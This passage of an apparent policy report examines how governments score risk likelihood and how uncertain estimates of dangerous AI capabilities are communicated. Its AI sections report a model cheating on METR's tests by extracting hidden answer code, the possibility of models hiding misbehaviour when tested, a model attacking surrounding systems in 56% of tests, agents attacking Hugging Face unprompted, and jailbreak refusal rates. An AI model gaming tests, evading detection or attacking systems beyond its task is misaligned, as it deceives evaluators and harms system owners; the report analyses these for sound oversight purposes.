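Officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so classifying a risk as malicious can lower its likelihood score, as with the serious AI breakout discussed earlier. This can also happen with rarer events. For example, an AI event with a constant 0.4% chance each year has a 0.8% chance over two years, which scores 2, and a 2.0% chance over five, which scores 3.

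The longer window is 2.5 times the shorter one, and each likelihood band spans a factor of five. If risks were spread evenly across the logarithmic scale, changing the label would move about 57% of them by one band (log 2.5 ÷ log 5), not just borderline cases. Risks below 0.04% a year are unaffected, because they score 1 either way.

The length of the assessment window matters more when a risk is rising. If the chance of an AI event is 0.1% in the first year and doubles each year after that, the total chance is 0.3% over two years and about 3.1% over five. The two-year window is meant for threats that change quickly, but here it would leave out most of the increase.

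A member of the House of Lords committee on risk planning said in Parallel Parliament's transcript *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that the government had rarely thought beyond two years and that its system was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks. Later that year, the government moved to a five-year horizon for accidents and natural hazards.

### The extremes that a reasonable worst case leaves out

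Before officials score anything, they choose the scenario, and a reasonable worst case excludes the most extreme versions of a risk by definition. Those versions may account for most of the expected loss. These figures for a disease outbreak are invented:

| Version | Chance over five years | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Reasonable worst case | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
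| Extreme | 0.01% | 50 million | 5,000 |

Officials would score the middle row and leave out the bottom one, which accounts for 82% of the 6,100 expected deaths. They could do this even if they judged every likelihood correctly, because a 0.01% chance seemed too remote to plan for.

The Cabinet Office asks for a reasonable worst case for every risk so that nobody compares the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to documents published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. This makes the comparisons consistent only if departments agree on what is reasonable. Mamuji and Etkin point out that American guidance uses "credible" and "plausibly" in a similar way, and that users can interpret such words very differently.

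Before 2020, the UK government ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks, but it had influenza in mind. The speaker who opened the same Lords debate recalled hearing that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths (Parallel Parliament, 2023). A toll of 100 would score 3 on today's scale. By the time of the debate, the toll was about 211,000, over 2,000 times as many.

Other countries also set their limits too low. Kevin Kohler's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, a 2023 report from the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, compares nine European assessments. According to Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's summary of the report, COVID-19 was worse than the most severe pandemic scenario in most of the assessments, although it killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had severity categories that roughly reached its level,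 and even those categories couldn't have distinguished COVID-19 from something worse.

### Catastrophes missing from the register altogether

Some governments leave out whole hazards as well as extreme versions of them. Boyd and Wilson (*Risk Analysis*, 2023) examined five national risk assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophes in them. The Norwegian assessment mentions in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but doesn't discuss how that would affect the world.

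Kohler's comparison has a similar gap. The Swiss assessment put the chance of an eruption affecting Switzerland at 1 in 70,000, while the UK's gave between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4. According to Boyd and Wilson, neither assessment mentions the chance, about 1 in 625, of an eruption somewhere in the world on the scale of Mount Tambora's in 1815. Such an eruption could devastate harvests even in countries its ash didn't reach.

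Boyd and Wilson estimate that several risks to humanity's survival each have a higher expected loss over a single year than anything commonly found in a national assessment, even counting only people alive today. They therefore argue that governments don't need to care about distant generations to take these risks seriously. As a rough illustration, a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone in the UK is killed comes to 69 expected deaths a year. That is about 345 over five years, compared with 40 for Risk A in the earlier table, which scored 12.

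The example assumes the one-in-a-million figure. Boyd and Wilson accept that the true likelihoods are very uncertain, but they point out that governments already publish uncertain likelihoods. Switzerland put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. Converted to five-year likelihoods, those estimates would score 4 and 2 on the UK scale. A government that tolerates a two-band revision for solar storms can't easily cite uncertainty as a reason to omit an asteroid impact or an engineered pandemic.

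Governments can include such risks in their assessments. The European Commission recommends that national assessments include any risk, however rare, whose impact could exceed 0.6% of gross national income, and that they ideally look 25 to 35 years ahead. In the United States, Congress required an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over 30 years. RAND (2024) carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, covering AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. An event with a constant 0.4% chance each year has about an 11% chance of happening at least once in 30 years.

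### Correcting for a flawed argument

An official who avoids all these faults could still start from a likelihood that is too low. Human extinction has never happened, so any estimate of its likelihood depends on an argument rather than a recorded frequency, and that argument could be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how much this possibility matters when the estimate is tiny.

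A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe (*X*) at one in a million has estimated P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound (*A*). The official needs P(*X*), which also accounts for the chance that the argument is flawed.

The catastrophe can happen in two ways, with the argument sound or with it flawed, and these exclude each other. So their probabilities add up:

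P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(*X* and *A*) equals P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*), and the same goes for the other term. This gives:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)P(not *A*)

Suppose the official is 99% confident in the argument and thinks the catastrophe would have a 1% chance if it were flawed. Then:

P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

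That is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the report's figure. Roughly 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so refining the argument's calculation would barely change it. Even if the analysts reduced their figure to one in a billion, the official's estimate would still be about one in 10,000.

On the UK matrix, probabilities of one in a million and one in 10,000 both score 1 for likelihood. If a disaster would kill the whole population, correcting its estimated probability from one in a million to one in 10,000 would raise the expected deaths from 69 to about 7,000 without changing its position on the matrix.

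Even for careful scientific work, 99% confidence may be reasonable. Ord and colleagues estimate from retraction rates that between 0.1% and 1% of papers have serious flaws, and they regard this as a lower bound because journals retract only the most obvious failures. They note that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. If an official is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model given the theory, and 99.9% sure of the calculations, overall confidence is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999, or about 98.8%. Simple slips happen even in expensive projects, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

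The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to defend, and the answer depends heavily on it. With 99% confidence in the argument throughout, the results are:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Corrected likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in a million |

An official who does not know which row to use has learned that one in a million is probably too low, but not by how much. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values for these terms are rarely available, but argue that crude ones are enough to change how people should regard some risk calculations.

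Ord and colleagues argue that there is hardly any room below one in a million, so if an estimate that low is flawed, nearly any alternative is higher. This is their reply to the objection that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. The same method lowers very high estimates. If an argument for a 20% chance of catastrophe has only a 50% chance of being sound, and the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 1%, the corrected figure is 10.5%. That is about half the original estimate, a much smaller change than the hundredfold correction to the earlier, reassuring estimate.

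No argument is certain, so the official can never get rid of the extra risk, but a second, independent argument can shrink it. If two arguments both support a likelihood of one in a million, and each has a separate 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. The corrected likelihood then falls from one in 10,000 to about two in a million. If an AI developer claims that a dangerous failure is nearly impossible, a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the first would lower the estimated likelihood more than further work on the original argument.

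### The case for keeping the matrix

Emergency planners have a different job from people who compare threats to humanity. The UK government says the register is for risk and resilience practitioners, and it wants preparations that are "proportionate and effective". Planners need to know how many deaths they can prevent, which may have little to do with how many are expected. Suppose a programme could prevent half of the 40 deaths expected from risk A, saving 20 people on average. If the same money could prevent only 0.1% of the 10,000 deaths expected from risk B, it would save 10, and risk A would be the better choice. If it could prevent 1%, it would save 100, and risk B would be better. Neither the matrix nor expected loss shows how many deaths a programme could prevent, which is one reason Cox concludes that officials can't allocate resources effectively from a matrix's categories.

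This is a good reason to leave an asteroid out of a county's flood and fire plans, but it doesn't apply to prevention. Much of what a government could do about dangerous AI has to happen before any emergency. If planners leave those decisions to someone else, whoever makes them needs a ranking that includes extreme scenarios. Hilton told the Lords in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the UK was likely to be poorly prepared for low-probability, high-impact risks and for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

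Critics of the matrix face a harder problem, which is that expected loss can depend mostly on speculation. If a catastrophe would kill 69 million people, a likelihood of one in a million gives 69 expected deaths and one in a billion gives 0.069. Nobody could tell from evidence which likelihood is right, yet the first ranks the catastrophe ahead of risk A and the second ranks it far behind. Anyone who wanted money for a pet concern could move it to the top of the list by claiming a large enough disaster.

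Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should treat warnings of disaster, argues that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That seems right for the figures experts have given. The lowest forecast Saeri and colleagues mention for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, and even that chance of 800 million deaths would come to 80,000 expected deaths worldwide. The argument is weaker when the probability comes mostly from the flawed-argument correction, because an official who puts 1% in the second term for every conceivable disaster will rate them all as catastrophic risks.

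Expected loss also treats a steady loss and a ruinous one as equal if their averages match. Mamuji and Etkin imagine a community that loses 1% of its assets every year and another with a 1% yearly chance of losing everything. The average loss is the same, but the first community can carry on indefinitely while the second may never recover. Someone who worries that estimates of extreme losses are speculative would give those losses less weight than expected loss does, and someone who worries about ruin would give them more. Officials have to choose between these views, and they can't do so by arithmetic alone.

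The last argument for the matrix is that it is easy to use. A council officer, a doctor and a fire chief can discuss where a flood belongs on a grid without knowing any probability theory. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop, though he warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning the method entirely, and say that matrix ratings should inform decisions but not determine them.

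Boyd and Wilson would go further and replace the matrix with a list of risks in order of expected loss. Before ranking anything, they want officials to debate openly and agree on the type of scenario, the period and the *discount rate*, which sets how much less a future death counts than a present one. When they varied the scenario, the period (one year or 50), the discount rate (0% or 3%) and the decision rule for six hypothetical risks, the order of priority changed in seven of the eight analyses. At 3%, a death 50 years from now counts for about 23% of a death today, which can push a slow-building catastrophe down the list. Officials who use a matrix make similar choices about scenarios and periods, usually without asking the public.

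## Communicating uncertain estimates of dangerous AI capabilities

To rank a dangerous AI capability, whether with a risk matrix or by expected loss, an official needs to know how likely it is to cause serious harm. AI developers and testers rarely provide that estimate. They report that a model did well in a test, or warn that it "could" help an attacker, and the official has to work out what they are claiming and how sure they are.

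### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can hack into computer networks. The developer could mean:

- that the model broke into certain systems in a test;
- that people using the released model could break into real systems;
- that such break-ins are likely to do serious harm within some period.

Testers can observe a test result directly, but deciding whether it carries over to real use takes judgement, because real systems have defenders and real users may be more or less skilled than the testers. Estimating the likelihood of harm also requires judging how many people will try to cause it, what they will attack and whether anyone will stop them.

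The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls part of this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. A model might do worse in use than in a test because its users don't know what to ask, or better because attackers can give it tools and time that the testers didn't.

Sometimes the model itself starts the attack, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In those cases, its *propensities* (what it tends to do when it has the choice) matter as much as its abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the two as separate things to measure and describes the science of measuring both as nascent. It also says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

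### What a usable statement contains

An official can act on a statement about a dangerous capability if it includes:

- the exact claim and the period it covers;
- a number or a range;
- the quality of the evidence;
- what would change the estimate;
- the decision it bears on.

Much of this follows *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), which advised the IPCC to define events precisely, explain where the uncertainty comes from, and print a numerical range beside every probability word. The range should be as wide as the evidence requires.

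A range is especially important for powerful models, because a single figure would hide more of the uncertainty about their risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports simulations, based on expert estimates, of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyber attack at three levels of AI capability. For almost every kind of attack, the estimates of total risk covered a wider range as the AI became more capable.

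The evidence needs its own rating because a 2% estimate can come from decades of records or from one afternoon's discussion. Evidence theory formally separates the estimate from the strength of its evidence by using different figures for belief and plausibility. The list should also include the decision, because it determines how precise the estimate has to be. In the earlier example of a manual backup, the department only needed to know whether the chance of sudden AI development was above 0.56%. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes the related argument that predictions and scenarios about advanced AI are underused because nothing translates them into the capabilities a government needs.

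An invented statement that meets the standard might read: "We estimate a 1–4% chance that AI agents will disable a UK essential service for more than a day by October 2028. This is the judgement of twelve experts who saw tests of three models. No such event has happened before. We would at least double the estimate if a model completed our power-grid test without help. A manual backup is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.6%." This is longer than "AI could threaten essential services", but a Treasury official could check and dispute it.

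### How readers turn words into numbers

The IPCC gives each of its probability words a fixed meaning. "Very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, and "very likely" means one above 90%. Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understood these meanings by showing 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence's authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also open a table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each word.

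| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |

Among readers who saw no numbers in the sentence, the median estimate was the same for "very unlikely" as for "unlikely". The table of definitions helped only slightly. The wording of the sentences could explain part of the error, since the researchers had reworded four of them, mostly into double negatives such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not" become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word.

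Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, studied samples covering 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the number of valid responses as almost 11,000.

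Readers are therefore likely to overestimate the chance of rare catastrophes. Verbal scales also lack separate terms for very low probabilities. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, and the UK's "remote chance" covers everything up to 5%. An official who wants to distinguish one in 100 from one in a million has to use numbers.

Organisations also use the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several official scales. On NATO's scale, "highly likely" means more than 90%, but on the UK's it means 80–90%, so an analyst who moved from one to the other would have to use a different term for the same probability.

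One remedy is to redefine probability words to fit how people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues built such scales in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. By Budescu's account, about 40% of readers' estimates were consistent with the new climate scale, compared with 26% for the IPCC's, so most estimates were still inconsistent with it. Redefining the words this way also widens the extreme categories, while someone describing a rare disaster needs narrower ones.

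Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numerical range is printed beside them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public, most of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports and measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the range followed the word in brackets. Putting the same range in a separate table or a pop-up made little difference, probably because few people look. In an earlier study by Budescu's group, participants opened the table about one time in eight.

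Many organisations prefer words to numbers because they worry that numbers look too precise. Giving a range largely addresses this worry. Budescu and colleagues found that volunteers who were shown narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, so readers seem to notice how much precision a writer is claiming.

### Severe outcomes and detailed stories

The number people attach to a probability word also depends on the event it describes. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton's *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990) showed that the number varies with how common and how severe readers think the event is. Adam Harris and Adam Corner later found the severity effect using environmental hazards and the IPCC's phrases.

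In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert suggest that people read "possibly" as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe because they think the speaker is being tactful. They asked 810 people in France to imagine that their doctor had told them they would "possibly" develop insomnia or deafness, two conditions about equally common there. On average, participants thought "possibly" best fitted a 59% chance of insomnia and a 67% chance of deafness. Sixty percent thought the doctor was being tactful about the deafness, compared with 17% for the insomnia. Among the 295 who thought the doctor was unsure about both, the difference between the two probabilities disappeared.

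If people read official reports the way they interpret a family doctor's words, some will take "a catastrophe is possible" as a polite way of saying it is probable. The effect may be weaker with governments, or even reversed for readers who expect officials to exaggerate. Numbers don't entirely remove it either. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber found that context changed people's sense of certainty about an event even when experts had given them a numerical forecast.

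Detail in a scenario can distort an estimate before anyone communicates it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1983, using 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended, both in that year. The second scenario is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% with the invasion added.

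Mention of the invasion may have reminded forecasters of a way for relations to break down that the other group had overlooked. If so, 0.47% could be the better estimate, but the chance of a suspension for any reason should then be at least as high. Anyone asking experts about an AI scenario can guard against this inconsistency by first asking how likely the broad event is, such as AI agents disabling an essential service, and then asking what share of that likelihood the detailed scenario accounts for.

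### The UK's forecasts to 2025

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023, uses the intelligence analysts' probability yardstick. It lists the yardstick's percentages at the end, so some of the forecasts can be checked.

| Event | Term used | Yardstick range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers release larger, better language models | almost certain | 95–100% | happened |
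| The pace of development slows | unlikely | 25–35% | apparently did not happen |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | highly unlikely | 10–20% | did not happen |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | unlikely | 25–35% | did not happen, but came closer |
| Unanticipated risks emerge | almost certain | 95–100% | too vague to check |

METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, could complete software tasks about as long as expected from the trend. Open models such as DeepSeek's narrowed the gap with closed models that year but did not take a clear lead.

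The hacking forecast is harder to judge, partly because "by 2025" could mean the start or end of the year. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used its Claude model for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign, with people stepping in at a few decision points. That isn't full automation, though officials hadn't defined the term. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without human direction, but the forecast had expired by then.

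These results are respectable, but the test is easy. A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 25–35% was wrong. If the true chances of the three "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" events were at the midpoints of their ranges, and the events were independent, the chance that none of them would happen was 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.85, or about 42%. The outcome is therefore consistent with sound forecasts, but also with true chances that were much lower.

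The bigger weakness is that many of the most important sentences use no term from the yardstick. Officials wrote that generative AI would sharply increase the speed and scale of "some threats", and that synthetic media "could" make up "a large proportion" of online content by 2026. "Could" is not on the yardstick, and "a large proportion" is too vague to check. They also did not state what evidence would change each forecast or which decision it was meant to inform.

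The UK government's companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, uses the same phrase without defining it. It concludes that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, but that many experts consider this "highly unlikely". On the yardstick in Annex B, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%. A careful reader of both papers could therefore conclude that many experts saw a 10–20% chance of an existential threat, which is almost certainly not the intended meaning. Annex A also gives no time period for the estimate.

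### Three time horizons for one model

Even a number can mislead if readers don't know how the testers counted. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

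The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and published three estimates.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
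| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. Someone could accurately quote METR's figure of 11 hours to reassure a minister, or its figure of 270 hours to alarm one.

The right way to count cheating depends on the question. A company that wants reliable software should treat it as failure. An attacker doesn't care about the rules, so the 11.3-hour figure may understate the danger of a model that finds a forbidden shortcut. But a shortcut through a badly designed test might not exist in a real network, so counting every cheat as a success probably overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

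METR handled the uncertainty well by publishing all three figures and warning that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An official should therefore judge the conclusion by that evidence rather than the time horizons. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. It said this had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

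METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour. Unusually, METR also stated what would change its view. It could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

METR had been able to make a simpler statement about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It named the dangers it considered, which were automated AI research and "rogue replication" (AI systems spreading copies of themselves), and judged the model a low-risk improvement. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This statement meets more of the standard, although METR still put no number on "low-risk".

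### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The wording of OpenAI's announcements about its next model, GPT-6 Astra, changed within a month. OpenAI requires further safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a *capability threshold*. Its highest cyber level, Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model was at the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company believed Astra met it. The *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, calls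 Astra OpenAI's first model to reach Critical.

"Cannot rule out" is equally true of a 2% chance and a 90% chance. If tests can't yet rule out a harmful capability, as the Singapore document holds, the phrase is true of many models, including harmless ones. Readers could tell that OpenAI meant something stronger only because it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' headline, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), omitted the uncertainty, though the article's first sentence included it.

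The August statement was better than the UK's forecasts in one respect, because it named an ability, a threshold and the actions that followed. A company that waited for certainty before taking precautions would have worked on a Critical model under weaker controls for 25 days. But a rough probability would have helped others, such as a hospital's IT department, decide how urgently to prepare, and let outsiders check OpenAI's judgement on 1 September.

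By then the evidence was much better. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known security flaws. OpenAI was concerned the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. In trials run by experts, Astra also took over a computer through a well-protected web browser.

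All of this concerns what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". The published exploit results come from a version with special access, not the default product. Separately, OpenAI believes its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This claim about harm is less precise because OpenAI gives no probability or time period for it.

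The figures it gives for those safeguards are also test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate is less reassuring if someone can try repeatedly. Ten such attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the refusals at least once. This is not the chance of an attack, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, such as classifiers and account monitoring.

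OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A zero is stronger evidence when there are more tests. After 20 tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. METR's warning also applies here, because a model that recognised the test would also have made no attempt. OpenAI takes the result as evidence of better alignment, which may be right, but the zero alone is consistent with both explanations.

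### A null result in biology

A test in which AI makes no clear difference is just as easy to misread. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could, if misused, contribute to a biological weapon. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

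Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. A newspaper could fairly report that AI made no statistically significant difference, but not that it made no difference, because too few people finished to establish that. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large reduction in the success rate and more than a doubling.

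The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher with AI than without it. Because the researchers chose this analysis afterwards, it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been, but it suggests that AI helps modestly and makes a very large average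 effect unlikely.

Even a precise result would have applied only to mid-2025 models, beginners and separate tasks. The models had no safety classifiers, which may have made them more helpful than the public versions. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and newer models are more capable. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, so it can't test the UK government's 2023 forecast that physical supply chains would remain an obstacle for attackers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

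The likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people try, which a trial like this doesn't measure. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If AI makes each attempt 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 13.3%. If AI also leads ten times as many groups to try, the chance rises to about 76%. Someone who looked only at the higher success rate per attempt would miss most of the increase.

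### What a likelihood adds to a scenario

A scenario with a stated likelihood, like those in the UK register, meets the first two parts of the standard because it specifies an event and a period and gives a range. This is much better than "could" or "cannot rule out". The register's confidence ratings also partly describe the evidence, but they don't show whether an estimate rests on tests, forecasts or analogies.

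It doesn't say what would change the estimate, and for AI this is a serious omission. Take the scenario of AI agents disabling an essential service within two years. For that to happen, a model has to be capable of it, and then somebody has to use it that way, or the model has to do so unprompted, and the defences have to fail. Two experts could both put the likelihood at 2% for very different reasons:

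| | Chance that a model is capable | Chance of the event if so | Likelihood now | Likelihood once a model is known to be capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Expert B | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 80% |

Both estimates score 3 on the register. If a developer then announces a model that can clearly do it, Expert A's estimate doubles but stays in the same band, while Expert B's rises 40-fold and moves to the top band. A planner who had seen only the 2% figure would not know whether the announcement was a minor update or an emergency.

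The scenario gives planners an event to prepare for, such as a hospital losing its computers, but whether a particular backup is worth buying also depends on its cost and how much harm it would prevent. Officials could meet more of the standard by publishing the likelihood in two parts, the chance that a model has the dangerous capability and the chance of harm if it does. Developers' announcements and independent tests are mostly evidence about the first, so planners could update it when a new model came out without asking the experts to start again.

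## Rating the evidence separately from the likelihood

An official who sees only a 2% estimate can't tell whether it comes from good records or a guess, so several methods rate the evidence separately.

The most mathematical of these methods comes from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends it for AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse.) Lohn is a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

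### A die with three unseen sides

In Lohn's main example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The unseen sides could have anything on them. There are three slightly different questions about the next roll, each with its own reasonable answer.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? (belief) | 1/6 | one side definitely has a star |
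| How likely is a star? (probability) | 1/3 | one of the three seen sides has a star |
| How plausible is a star? (plausibility) | 4/6 | only two sides are definitely blank |

*Belief* is the weight of evidence that supports a proposition, and *plausibility* is one minus the weight of evidence against it. The gap between them, 3/6, is the person's ignorance.

Some of the uncertainty about this die comes from randomness, which can't be reduced by studying the die, and the rest comes from ignorance, which could be removed by looking at the other three sides. Risk analysts call these *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. If exactly one of the unseen sides turned out to have a star, belief, probability and plausibility would all be 2/6, but the roll would still be random.

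A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has examined a whole die and found two stars will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, and so may someone who has seen only half of Lohn's die. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives an engineering example in which any of three components could have caused a failure. An expert on component A gives it a 30% chance of being responsible but knows nothing about B or C. Analysts often split the remaining 70% evenly between B and C, and the resulting 35% figures look precise but come from complete ignorance. Evidence theory lets an analyst assign the 70% to "B or C" without dividing it.

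Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes from ignorance. In one study he cites, AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Repeating the simulation would make that frequency more precise, but it would not show how far real leaders would follow an AI system's advice, or how well a simulation of two rival powers represents a world with several.

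### Certainty for, certainty against, and ignorance

Lohn writes each expert's view as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that a catastrophe will occur, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief in a catastrophe is *C*, and its plausibility is 1 − *N*, or *C* + *I*. For a star on the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

*N* isn't simply 1 − *C*. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the jury has 80% belief in his guilt. The other 20% is the chance that the testimony is worthless, which is not evidence of his innocence, so the triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2].

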